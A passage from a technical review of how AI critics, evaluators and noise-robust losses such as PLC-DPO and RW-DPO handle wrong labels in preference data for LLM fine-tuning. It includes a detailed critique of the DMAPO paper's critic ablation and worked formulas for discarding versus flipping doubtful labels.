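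The row counts are another reason to doubt that the published rules fully describe the method. When Yao and colleagues removed the variance limit, the number of accepted responses rose from 1,871 to about 4,297. But three scores that all lie between 7 and 10, or all between 1 and 4, can't differ much. Among whole numbers, the only combinations that pass a threshold but fail the variance limit are 7, 7, 10 and 7, 10, 10 at the top, and 1, 1, 4 and 1, 4, 4 at the bottom. More than half of the 4,297 responses would need to have one of these four combinations, even though the evaluators usually agreed almost perfectly. That is possible, but a further rule in the gate seems at least as likely. In an earlier description of the code, which runhaoli-creator posted as *DMAPO* on GitHub, the gate combines the variance limit with "score-gap filtering", which may only be another name for the two thresholds.

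### What happened without the critic

Yao and colleagues trained Mistral on several versions of the data to see what each part of the method contributed. They tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, with GPT-4o scoring the answers from 1 to 10.

| Labels used for training | Responses | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | – | 7.41 |
| No gate | 54,236 | 7.05 |
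| One evaluator | 12,847 | 7.12 |
| Two evaluators | 5,203 | 7.22 |
| Three evaluators, no critic | 2,043 | 7.24 |
| Three evaluators and the critic | 1,871 | 7.50 |

Training made the model worse without the critic and slightly better with it. The scores varied by only about 0.05 or 0.06 between training runs with different random seeds, so the seeds alone are unlikely to explain a difference of 0.26.

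It is still strange that going from all 54,236 responses to the best 2,043 raised the score by 0.19, while removing another 172, or 8.4% of those left, raised it by 0.26. If the critic caused the second gain, either those 172 responses were exceptionally harmful or something else changed when they were removed.

Yao and colleagues also varied the cap on the deduction. The model scored 7.24 with no critic, and 7.37, 7.46, 7.50 and 7.48 with caps of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. If the evaluators gave whole-number scores, all four caps should have produced the same labels, and the differences among the last four scores would have nothing to do with the cap. That would undermine what looks like the best evidence for the critic, which is that its effect grows with its influence and then levels off.

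The cap experiment supports the critic only if the scores were finer than the whole numbers they appear to be. If they were whole numbers, identical training data produced results up to 0.13 apart. That is half the critic's apparent effect and more than the reported variation between seeds would suggest. Rerunning the evaluators for each cap could also have caused the differences, although the paper describes the rest of the pipeline as fixed. Publishing the number of responses that passed the gate at each cap would largely settle the question.

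The earlier description of the code gives another reason to doubt that the seeds capture all the noise. It lists the same 1,871 responses, with the same split between labels and the same average scores, yet runhaoli-creator reports 7.62 on MT-Bench for the trained model, compared with 7.50 in the paper. Ordinary fine-tuning on example responses scored 7.18 in the earlier version and 6.71 in the paper, while ORPO, a relative of DPO, scored 7.15 and then 7.42. The change in ORPO's score is as large as the critic's effect of 0.26. The training or testing set-up may have changed between versions, so comparisons within one version are more trustworthy than comparisons across them. But the earlier version has no result without the critic, so the estimate of the critic's effect rests on a single set of experiments. No independent group appears to have replicated it.

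The default settings also scored highest in the experiments that varied the cap and in those that varied the gate's overall strictness. A looser gate that accepted about 5% of responses scored 7.25, and a stricter one that accepted about 1% scored 7.18. If Yao and colleagues chose the defaults after seeing these scores, the defaults' 7.50 is partly luck, because they picked the best of several runs.

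### Other explanations for the gain

If the gain of 0.26 is real, the natural explanation, which nobody has checked, is that the critic found 172 responses that the evaluators had wrongly approved. Yao and colleagues had no human-verified labels for the candidate responses, so the critic's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both unknown. If the critic mostly vetoed good responses with some redundant phrasing, the labels would be no more accurate than before.

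A useful control would have been to remove 172 responses at random and train on the rest. The gain probably didn't come from having fewer examples, though. In another experiment, Yao and colleagues cut the 4,297 responses they had accepted without the variance limit to a random 1,871, and the MT-Bench score fell from 7.24 to 7.20.

If the scores are whole numbers, every response that the critic vetoed had a lowest score of exactly 7, which made it one of the weakest in the desirable group. Removing some responses with that score might help whether or not the critic's objections were sound. A better control would therefore compare the critic's 172 vetoes with 172 random vetoes from the same borderline group. Raising the threshold from 7 to 8 would be even simpler and would not require a critic.

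The critic may also have helped by changing the balance between the two labels. With whole-number scores it removes only desirable responses, so the set without the critic should have contained 1,123 desirable and 920 undesirable examples, or 55% and 45%. With the critic, the split was 51% and 49%. KTO averages its loss over all the examples, so this shifts some weight from encouraging good responses to discouraging bad ones. The shift is small and may not matter, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of an improvement in the labels. A simple test would be to reweight the two groups in the set without the critic.

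The critic may miss the same errors as the evaluators, because all four are the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B. If the model has learned something false, it will probably give a high score to a response that repeats the error and then find nothing wrong with it as the critic. Different instructions can still help, since a model told to search for flaws may catch an error it overlooked while judging helpfulness. But the gain can be small when the model is weak. In *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts on JudgeBench were right 50.3% of the time, and keeping only those that the same model rated highly on a second look raised this to 51.8%.

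The hardest result to reconcile with a special role for the critic comes from changing the evaluators. Yao and colleagues reworded the scoring instructions, made the factuality standard stricter, and replaced Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4o-mini:

| Evaluator and instructions | Overlap with the default set | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, default | 100% | 7.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, reworded | 84.7% | 7.47 |
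| Qwen3-8B, stricter on facts | 82.1% | 7.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.4% | 7.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.8% | 7.46 |

These changes replaced between 15% and 29% of the selected responses, far more than the 172 the critic changed, yet the score never fell by more than 0.05. If replacing that many responses has so little effect, it's odd that changing 172 should matter so much.

Each of these variants kept the critic, which may have helped all five versions by removing a few particularly damaging responses. The choice among the remaining responses might then not matter. But the experiment without the variance limit seems to have kept the critic too, and the model scored only 7.24. For that explanation to hold, the critic must help only in combination with a variance limit that, on paper, excludes hardly anything. Training each variant with and without the critic would show whether its effect is consistent.

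The critic-filtered labels improved on the original model's score of 7.41 only with KTO, which could use all 1,871 examples. To try the labels with methods that need pairs, Yao and colleagues matched desirable with undesirable responses to the same prompt, which gave them 742 pairs. With these, DPO scored 7.35, ORPO 7.32 and SimPO, another variant of DPO, 7.38. DPO and SimPO did worse with 10,000 ordinary pairs, scoring 7.08 and 7.23, but ORPO did better, scoring 7.42.

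### What the whole pipeline gains and costs

There is better evidence that DMAPO as a whole works, at least on Mistral. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 compare the trained model's responses with those of models trained by other methods. Neither judge had helped create the labels. On 129 held-out prompts, GPT-4o preferred DMAPO to SimPO 50.4% of the time and SimPO to DMAPO 27.1%, a lead of 23.3 points. Claude gave DMAPO a lead of 24.1 points. With so few prompts, the sampling error is roughly 15 points in either direction, so the lead is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

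The gate also accepted exactly 129 responses from the validation prompts, so these may be prompts on which the evaluators agreed easily. A further test avoids this problem by using 200 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations that played no part in creating the labels. In that test, DMAPO led SimPO by 24.0 points, as judged by GPT-4o. The other two opponents, ORPO and the reinforcement-learning method REINFORCE++, did slightly worse than SimPO against DMAPO in all three tests. None of the tests compared DMAPO with a version without its critic, so they can't show what the critic contributed.

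On the validation prompts, the trained model's probabilities fitted the gate's labels better than the original model's 90.7% of the time, compared with 87.5% after training without the critic. Qwen3-8B also created those labels, so Yao and colleagues are right to treat this as a check on whether the model learned what the labels encouraged, rather than as a measure of quality.

The results are weaker in mathematics. Mistral's MT-Bench mathematics score fell from 6.45 to 5.70, although its reasoning score rose from 7.15 to 7.45. Yao and colleagues suspect that the conciseness evaluator penalised long derivations and that the data contained few mathematics problems. DPO and SimPO lowered the mathematics score even more, so the critic is not obviously the cause. The drop is still disappointing for a method that specifically looks for reasoning flaws. Each category has only ten questions, and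 there are no category scores for training without the critic.

With a stronger starting model, the overall gain disappeared. Yao and colleagues repeated the process with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the gate accepted almost the same share of responses, 3.41%. The model trained with DMAPO scored 7.80 on MT-Bench, slightly below the original model's 7.85 but above the other preference-training methods, which scored between 7.55 and 7.75. They didn't test Llama without the critic.

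The method also takes a lot of computation for the amount of data it produces. It took 13.8 hours on A100 GPUs: 6.4 for writing responses, 6.8 for scoring them and only 0.6 for training. Most of the baselines took between 2 and 4 hours, although the slowest took 12. This comparison is a little unfair to DMAPO, because the baselines used existing public labels and their totals don't include the time spent creating them. On the other hand, a developer has to repeat DMAPO's generation and scoring for each new model. If the critic takes about as long to run as each evaluator, it accounts for about 1.7 hours, nearly three times as long as the training.

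### Critics with more influence

DMAPO's critic makes unusually small corrections to the evaluators' scores. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, covers models that assess other evaluators' scores and reasons, including some that can revise a judgement outright. Several other methods let a check outweigh the original score, and two of them also measure whether the resulting preferences are right, which DMAPO does not.

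Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, started with a reward model called ArmoRM and added the results of separate checks to its score:

$$r(x, y) = \lambda \, r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i \, a_i(x, y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $A_x$ is the set of checks that suit the prompt, $a_i$ is the result of a check, and $\lambda$ and the $w_i$ are weights, all set to 1. A language model first chooses which checks to run. The factuality check finds claims on which two responses differ, gathers evidence about those claims, and gives each response 0 or 1. Checking only the differences takes much less work than verifying every statement. The other check tests explicit requirements in the prompt, such as a word limit. A model writes and runs a short program for each requirement, then averages the results.

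The reward model might give a polished but inaccurate response 0.7 and a plain, accurate one 0.4. If the factuality check then gives them 0 and 1, the totals are 0.7 and 1.4, and the preference reverses. How often this happens depends on the spread of the reward model's scores, but a whole point can reverse more preferences than DMAPO's 0.15.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on pairs with known correct labels. They also tried a version in which the same language model, GPT-4o mini, scored each response directly instead of following the checking procedure. This shows whether any benefit comes from the checking or just from asking another model for its opinion. The figures are the percentages of pairs labelled correctly:

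| Method | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 55.7 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| With GPT-4o mini's direct scores | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| With GPT-4o mini's checks | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |

A second opinion made little consistent difference, while the checks raised accuracy by 13 to 17 points on all three benchmarks. The benchmarks suit the method, since Peng and colleagues chose parts of RM-Bench and JudgeBench that involve factual correctness and built IFBench to test explicit requirements. The results are still much stronger evidence for a critic than DMAPO's ablation, because Peng and colleagues measured the labels directly and controlled for the extra model.

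In the same experiments, accuracy depended heavily on the checking model. When Peng and colleagues used the weaker Llama 3 8B for the factuality check, accuracy on JudgeBench was 52.9%, compared with 55.5% when the language models scored the responses directly. Giving the GPT-4o mini version access to web search lowered average accuracy from 72.5% to 70.3%, perhaps because the search results contained irrelevant material. The choice of checks also mattered. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 76.7% when the researchers always ran the factuality check instead of letting the model decide whether to run it.

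Peng and colleagues then used the version with the weaker models to label training data. For each of 20,000 prompts, the model they were training wrote eight responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a pair for DPO. With the reward model's own labels, the trained model scored 51.6% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, down from 54.8% before training. With the checked labels, it scored 55.3%. Its accuracy at following explicit instructions was 58.2% with the checked labels and 52.7% with the reward model's. The benefit was less consistent when they relabelled an existing set of responses by other models. The TriviaQA score rose again, from 52.5% to 55.1%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 6.0 to 5.8.

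A check can also inform the evaluator's decision instead of adding to its score. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tests a system in which a model decides whether checking facts on the web, running code or checking arithmetic would help it compare two responses. It then runs the tools it chose, reads the results and picks the better response. If no tool looks useful, an ordinary AI evaluator decides.

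To test the fact check, Findeis and colleagues generated pairs of long factual answers and inserted errors into one answer in each pair. GPT-4o with a simple prompt picked the accurate answer 63% of the time, and adding the tools raised this to 81%. A more detailed prompt, which asked GPT-4o to write its own answer before judging, reached 78% without the tools and 80% with them, so a better prompt alone gave most of the improvement seen with the tools. Non-expert human annotators picked the accurate answer 77% of the time when they didn't declare a tie.

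The benefit was much larger for difficult programming problems. Even with the detailed prompt, GPT-4o chose the correct solution only 38% of the time, well below chance. The incorrect solutions came from GPT-4 and the correct ones from an existing dataset, so the evaluator may have preferred the style of a related model. Running the code raised accuracy to 72%. But on hard arithmetic problems, the detailed prompt alone was more accurate than every version with tools. On simple programming problems, the tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Good evaluators were already right more than 97% of the time on these problems, so a critic had little to correct and could still introduce mistakes.

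Some pipelines review scores only when the evaluators disagree. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), three AI evaluators score each attempt at a task from 1 to 5. A separate review follows if their scores differ by two points or more, if they disagree about a critical problem such as safety, or if two attempts tie. The pipeline discards cases that remain unclear. This takes less computation than DMAPO, which runs the critic on every response, but it would miss an error that all three evaluators shared. Human annotators audited some of the labels and agreed well with each other, with kappas between 0.71 and 0.86. *Fault-Tolerant Preference Alignment via Multi-Agent Verification* uses specialised checkers for factuality, safety, ethics and trustworthiness, and keeps a label only if at least *k* of the *n* checkers approve it. In theory, requiring more approvals can reduce the number of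 bad labels exponentially, but only if the checkers don't all make the same mistakes. In practice, stricter rules also hurt factual coverage on some datasets.

The boldest corrections come from a method for training models to summarise hospital stays. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, split each candidate summary into claims. A model then compares each claim with the patient's records and labels it as supported, contradicted or not addressed. Leaving out penalties for repetition and boilerplate, the summary's score is

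$$U = n_A - 3n_B - 0.5n_C + 0.25\min(n, 12)$$

where $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of supported, contradicted and unaddressed claims, and $n$ is the total. Take two summaries with twelve claims each. If one has 11 supported claims and one unaddressed claim, it scores 11 − 0.5 + 3 = 13.5. If the other has seven supported claims and five contradicted ones, it scores 7 − 15 + 3 = −5. A pair needs a gap of at least 2, and changing a single claim from supported to contradicted lowers the score by 4.

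With penalties this large, the easiest way to get a high score might be to say very little. Liu and colleagues guard against this by rewarding summaries for up to twelve checkable claims and discarding pairs in which the summaries' lengths differ by more than six claims. The preferred summary can contain at most two apparent contradictions, and the rejected one must contain at least one that the checker flags with high confidence.

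Liu and colleagues also checked the confident flags against labels from clinicians. Only 29% of the flagged claims were contradicted by the records, and the checker found 18% of all contradicted claims. About 8% of claims were contradicted, so in a batch of 1,000 the checker would flag about 50, and only 14 or so of those flags would be right. Its false-alarm rate is about 4%. Liu and colleagues therefore look for pairs with a large overall difference rather than letting any single flag decide a label. On average, the rejected summary had 4.8 apparent contradictions and the preferred one had 0.5. Mistakes about individual claims can partly cancel out over a whole summary, provided that the checker doesn't make the same kind of mistake throughout.

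After DPO training on 1,513 such pairs, the share of contradicted claims in the model's summaries fell from 10.7% to 1.9%, as measured by the checker that had created the labels. When measured by GPT-4o, which had played no part in creating them, the drop was much smaller, from 11.6% to 6.4%. Two researchers in the field compared summaries without knowing which model had written them. In 100 comparisons, they judged the trained model's summary more faithful 56 times and the original's 18 times. When Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method, they found that the gains came from the checker's role in choosing the pairs, while the limits on length and repetition kept the model from improving its score by writing less.

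## Discarding, flipping or down-weighting a doubtful label

When Liu and colleagues checked claims in hospital summaries, only 29% of the claims their checker confidently flagged as contradicted were actually contradicted. A critic with that many false alarms can still improve a dataset, depending on whether the developer discards a flagged label, flips it to the opposite verdict, reduces its weight in training or sends it to a person. DMAPO's critic, for example, mostly discards flagged labels.

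### When each correction helps

Let $p$ be the label accuracy before any correction. The critic flags a share $h$ of the wrong labels, which is its hit rate, and a share $f$ of the right ones, which is its false-alarm rate. If the developer discards every flagged label, the accuracy of the rest is

$$\frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)(1-h)}$$

If a share $p$ of labels are right, the ratio of right to wrong labels starts at $p/(1-p)$. Discarding the labels a critic flags multiplies this ratio by $(1-f)/(1-h)$, where $f$ and $h$ are the rates at which it flags right and wrong labels. The share of right labels therefore rises above $p$ whenever $h > f$, even if most of the critic's flags are mistaken.

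Flipping corrects a share $(1-p)h$ of all labels and spoils a share $pf$. Accuracy becomes $p(1-f) + (1-p)h$, which is an improvement only if

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This means that more than half of the flags must be correct. That gets harder as the original labels improve, because there are more correct labels that could be made wrong.

Suppose 1,000 labels have two possible values, 850 of them are right, and the critic flags half of the wrong ones:

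| | $f$ = 0.05 | $f$ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels flagged | 75 | 75 |
| Right labels flagged | 42.5 | 85 |
| Accuracy after discarding | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy after flipping | 88.3% | 84.0% |

If 85% of the labels are correct initially, flipping helps only if the hit rate is at least 5.7 times the false-alarm rate. It is ten times as high in the first column but only five times as high in the second, so flipping does harm in the second. The accuracy of the labels left after discarding is nearly the same in both columns. But flipping keeps all the data, and in the first column it leaves 882.5 correct labels, compared with 807.5 after discarding.

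Down-weighting is a compromise between keeping flagged labels and discarding them. If each flagged label in the first column counts half as much as the others, the weighted accuracy is 88.0%, compared with 85% originally and 91.5% after discarding. This may be worthwhile if the developer needs to keep all the examples.

If a person who is always right reviewed the flagged labels, accuracy would rise to 92.5% in both columns, and false alarms would only waste time. Correcting 75 labels would take about 118 reviews in the first column and 160 in the second. Real reviewers make mistakes. In the second column, 53% of the flagged labels are already right, so a reviewer has to be right more than 53% of the time to do better than leaving those labels unchanged.

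Developers rarely know $p$. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 6.1% of the labels in UltraFeedback are wrong. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) found that a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of a sample of UltraFeedback's labels. Disagreement isn't the same as error, but if these were the true error rates, the ratio $h/f$ would have to exceed 15.4 in the first case and 3.4 in the second. Discarding is safer partly because its condition doesn't depend on $p$.

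*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable graders in reinforcement learning, reports that training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

### Removing and flipping on real data

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared the two corrections on four public preference datasets. In their most successful method, six reward models voted on each pair, and a label counted as doubtful if more than half of them preferred the rejected response. Yeh and Li then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each version of the data and had a seventh reward model score its responses. Higher scores are better:

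| Dataset | Original labels | Doubtful pairs removed | Doubtful pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Yeh and Li tried both removing and flipping doubtful labels, with five ways of finding them, and removal scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons. One explanation is that too many of the flags were wrong. They found another when they read 50 of the flagged pairs from HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any information about the products, and the responses tended to be generic or made up. Flipping can't repair such a pair because it assumes that one of the two possible labels is right, and here neither was much use.

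These scores measure trained models. As Yeh and Li acknowledge, they had no verified labels, so they can't say how many errors each method found or how many correct labels it removed. The scoring model might also share some biases with the six models that voted.

Removing too many pairs can make the trained model worse. Another of their methods was to train reward models on the dataset itself and remove the pairs whose labels agreed least with those models. On UltraFeedback, removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs lowered the trained model's score from 4.11 to 3.99, 3.89, 3.84 and 3.73.

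Discarding also changes the mix of prompts, because errors tend to cluster on complex or ambiguous ones. Suppose 800 of 1,000 prompts are easy and 200 are hard, and the critic flags 5% of the labels on easy prompts and half of those on hard ones. Discarding the flagged labels leaves 760 easy prompts and 100 hard ones, so the hard share falls from 20% to 12%. The remaining labels may be more accurate, but the model trains on fewer hard prompts, where it probably needs the most training. DMAPO's gate is an extreme case that discards more than 96% of the responses.

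### When the critic shares the evaluator's blind spots

So far, $h$ has been a fixed number, but it depends on how similar the critic's mistakes are to the evaluator's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim. If one accepts a share $a$ of false claims, the other accepts a share $b$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

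$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

When the two error rates are equal, the share of the first model's errors that the second exposes simplifies to

$$h = (1-a)(1-\rho)$$

Two models that each accept 15% of false claims would catch 85% of each other's errors if those errors were independent. That share would fall to 54% if the errors had a correlation of 0.36, and to zero if the correlation were 1.

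Using a critic from a different family of models helped less than expected when Gorbett and colleagues tested it. They gave 15 open-weight models true and false claims and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A model from another family may make different mistakes but also more of them. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so it is better to test a particular pair than to rely on the models having different developers.

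Choosing more accurate models as judges doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different type of AI judge and found that the judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels. Passing cases from one judge to another brought only small gains.

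A critic's average hit rate doesn't show which kinds of error it misses. Suppose 50 of the 150 wrong labels in the earlier example are isolated slips and 100 come from a misconception that the evaluator and critic share. If the critic flags 80% of the slips but only 10% of the shared errors, it flags 50 wrong labels, for an overall hit rate of 33%. A developer who tested it only on slips would have expected 80%. After the flagged labels are discarded, shared errors make up 90% of the remaining wrong labels, up from 67%. The critic may also flag right labels that contradict the misconception, so the misconception can raise $f$ as well as lower $h$.

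Errors that match a model's own mistakes can harm training. *Checking the Checkers* covers an experiment in which the wrong reference answers came from the model's own errors. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong in this way and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

### Sending doubtful labels to people

A person may catch errors that the models miss, but can't review every label. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes Annotation with Critical Thinking (ACT), a method for choosing which labels people review. One model labels every item, a critic estimates the probability that each label is wrong, and people review the labels rated most likely to be wrong until the budget runs out.

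Lin and colleagues tested six models on six classification tasks involving images, short texts and questions about medical scans. They measured the hit rate, which is the share of labelling errors that people would correct if their reviews were always right, and averaged it over every possible number of reviews. Choosing labels to review at random would score about 50%.

When GPT-4o was the labeller, the best critic was usually a different model, although GPT-4o was still competitive on most tasks as a critic of its own labels. Lin and colleagues recommend using the most accurate model as the labeller and the second most accurate as the critic, which fits the finding that accuracy matters as well as independence. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and most results come from a single run, so the ranking of particular models is of little use now.

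The critic did better when it reasoned step by step before estimating the probability of an error, with gains of up to 22%. Lin and colleagues also showed the critic the labeller's reasoning and asked it to look for faults, which is closer to process-level evaluation. But on four of the six tasks, the critic did best when it reasoned for itself from the item and its label. The labeller's reasoning may have persuaded the critic as well as exposing mistakes, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

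Lin and colleagues then trained small models on the corrected labels, with GPT-4o as both labeller and critic. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a model trained only on human labels reached 88.7% accuracy, and one trained only on GPT-4o's labels reached 81.6%. When people reviewed 11.5% of GPT-4o's labels, accuracy rose to 88.0%. The gap between models trained on ACT's labels and those trained on fully human labels was under two points on five of the six tasks and 3.3 points on the other. But for irony detection, people had to review a third of the data. Lin and colleagues also set each task's review budget to GPT-4o's actual error rate, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

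Because people review suspicious items more often than others, the corrected sample is unrepresentative. ACT can compensate by adjusting the training loss for each item:

$$\ell^{m} + \left(\ell^{h} - \ell^{m}\right)\frac{\delta}{\pi}$$

Here $\ell^m$ is the loss using the machine's label, $\ell^h$ is the loss using the human's, $\pi$ is the item's chance of review, and $\delta$ is 1 if a person reviewed it and 0 otherwise. If an item had a 1-in-50 chance of review, its correction counts 50 times. The weighted loss is right on average, but such large multipliers can make training very unstable. On a task of recognising car models, one version reached only 11.5% accuracy. Reviewing every item above a threshold gave 86.0%, because $\pi$ is then 1 for each reviewed item. However, errors below the threshold have no chance of correction, so the loss is no longer guaranteed to be right on average.

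None of these tasks involved preference pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) does use people to label pairs, and it shows an AI evaluator similar human-labelled pairs before the evaluator labels a new one, so one human judgement can influence many AI labels.

### Inferring errors from the model in training

It is also possible to look for wrong labels without a critic or a reviewer. If most labels are right, a model that learns from them should start to disagree with some of the wrong ones. DPO already calculates the necessary quantity, the margin:

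$$m = \beta\,(r_w - r_l)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the values of $r$ from the KTO formula for the preferred and rejected responses, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The margin is positive if training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and negative if training has lowered this relative probability despite the label.

PLC-DPO (Posterior Label Correction DPO), which Cho and colleagues published in August 2026, uses the margin to weight three possibilities for each pair, namely that the label is right, that it is flipped, or that the pair is a tie. The method converts the margin to $z$, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the recent average. A high $z$ gives more weight to the label being right, a low $z$ to a flip, and a value near zero to a tie. With the default settings, and ignoring some fixed starting constants, a pair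 with $z = -1$ gets weights of about 2% for right, 91% for flipped and 6% for a tie.

PLC-DPO uses a different loss for each possibility: ordinary DPO for the first, DPO with the responses swapped for the second, and a loss that pulls the margin towards zero for the third. Training starts with ordinary DPO and adds the correction later, applying it more strongly when one possibility clearly outweighs the others. The correction adds almost no computation. In a timing test of 110 training steps, PLC-DPO took 377 seconds and DPO took 378.

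RW-DPO (Reliability-Weighted DPO), which Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced in October 2026, gives each label a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If $g$ is the model's agreement with the label, from −1 to 1, the method treats the probability of seeing that label as

$$\frac{1}{2} + \left(w - \frac{1}{2}\right)g$$

A weight $w$ of 1 means full trust, 0.5 means the label carries no information, and 0 reverses it. If a label strongly contradicts the model's prediction, with $g = -0.8$, the probability of seeing that label is 10% at full trust and 90% after reversal. The method adds a penalty for lowering $w$, because otherwise it could discount or reverse every label that contradicts the model's prediction. Labels that match the prediction, or contradict it only mildly, keep a weight of exactly 1. The penalty levels off for very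 low weights, so the better fit from completely reversing a label can outweigh it.

PLC-DPO subtracts the average margin from each pair's margin, so it can treat a pair's label as possibly flipped merely because the model agrees with it less strongly than usual. RW-DPO doesn't subtract the average, so it treats a label as possibly flipped only when the model disagrees with it.

### How well the two methods found artificial flips

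Luo and colleagues tested both methods on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, after flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and used a reward model to compare its responses with those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. With ordinary DPO, the model won 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5% of the time as the share of flipped labels rose. With PLC-DPO it won about 54% of the time at every flip rate, and with RW-DPO between 53.4% and 55.1%.

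That looks as if both methods repaired the labels, but they identified few of the flips. The first two columns below give RW-DPO's hit and false-alarm rates. The last two apply the earlier formulas to show what discarding or flipping everything it flagged would have done to the labels:

| Labels flipped | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy before | If discarded | If flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
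| 10% | 30.8% | 10.8% | 90% | 92.1% | 83.4% |
| 20% | 30.7% | 11.4% | 80% | 83.6% | 77.0% |
| 30% | 29.6% | 12.9% | 70% | 74.3% | 69.9% |

These accuracies count only the artificial flips as errors, although UltraFeedback already contained some wrong labels. In each case, discarding the doubtful labels would have helped a little, but flipping them would not have. Luo and colleagues sensibly chose settings that rule out reversal, so the weight of even the most strongly contradicted label falls no lower than about 0.54, at which the label has almost no influence.

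Luo and colleagues found that PLC-DPO's corrections targeted flipped pairs no better than chance. When 20% of the labels were flipped, 20% of its total correction fell on flipped pairs, compared with 43% for RW-DPO. Cho and colleagues had reported a better result at the same flip rate, with a flipped pair receiving a higher flip weight than an unaltered pair 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. But they accumulated the weights over training, while Luo and colleagues recalculated them from the finished model, which may have memorised some of the flipped labels by then.

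Either way, better labels can't explain most of the gain in win rate. Both methods also beat DPO when trained on the original labels, with win rates of 53.8% for PLC-DPO and 52.8% for RW-DPO. With 30% of labels flipped, they were worse than DPO at predicting the original labels of held-out pairs (about 61% accuracy, compared with 65%). Cho and colleagues found that removing PLC-DPO's flip option lowered its average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, but that experiment used the original UltraFeedback labels. Reversing some of the training signal seems to help for reasons other than correcting mistakes, perhaps by stopping the model from fitting the labels too closely.

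### Why random flips are easier to find than systematic errors

A randomly flipped label is usually easy to detect because similar pairs have correct labels. Take 100 pairs in which one response is plain and accurate and the other is polished but wrong. If 20 of the labels are flipped at random, the model can still learn to prefer accuracy from the other 80, and its predictions will tend to disagree with the 20. But if the evaluator mistakes polish for accuracy and gets 90 of the 100 wrong, the model will learn to prefer polish, and its predictions will disagree with the 10 correct labels. In this group, the false-alarm rate is higher than the hit rate, so even discarding the labels the model disagrees with increases the share that are wrong.

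Something similar happened when Cho and colleagues flipped labels on what they call hard pairs. A flipped pair received a higher flip weight than an unaltered one only 29% of the time when 5% of the labels were flipped, 49% when 20% were flipped, and 59% when 30% were flipped. At the two lower rates, the method therefore tended to score the corrupted labels as more trustworthy than the rest. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can mislead when the model in training and its frozen starting version share systematic errors.

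Luo and colleagues also simulated label flips that depended on an irrelevant feature of each pair. RW-DPO had the lowest average error of the methods they tested, but no method recovered the true preference when 40% of the labels were flipped.

Other methods try to allow for systematic errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the probability of a flip depend on the content of the pair, which works only if the developer's model of that dependence is accurate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's responses to GPT-3's, whatever their quality. The paper proposes a training loss that tolerates different error rates in the two directions, but its theory assumes that these rates don't vary with the responses' content.

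Having only one label per pair also limits how well any method can identify flipped labels. Luo and colleagues prove that if right and flipped labels are equally likely, even someone who knew the true preference margin $d$ for every pair would misclassify a share $1/(1+e^{|d|})$ of the labels. The error rate is 5% if 95% of people would prefer one response, but 40% if only 60% would, because a surprising label may reflect an honest minority opinion.

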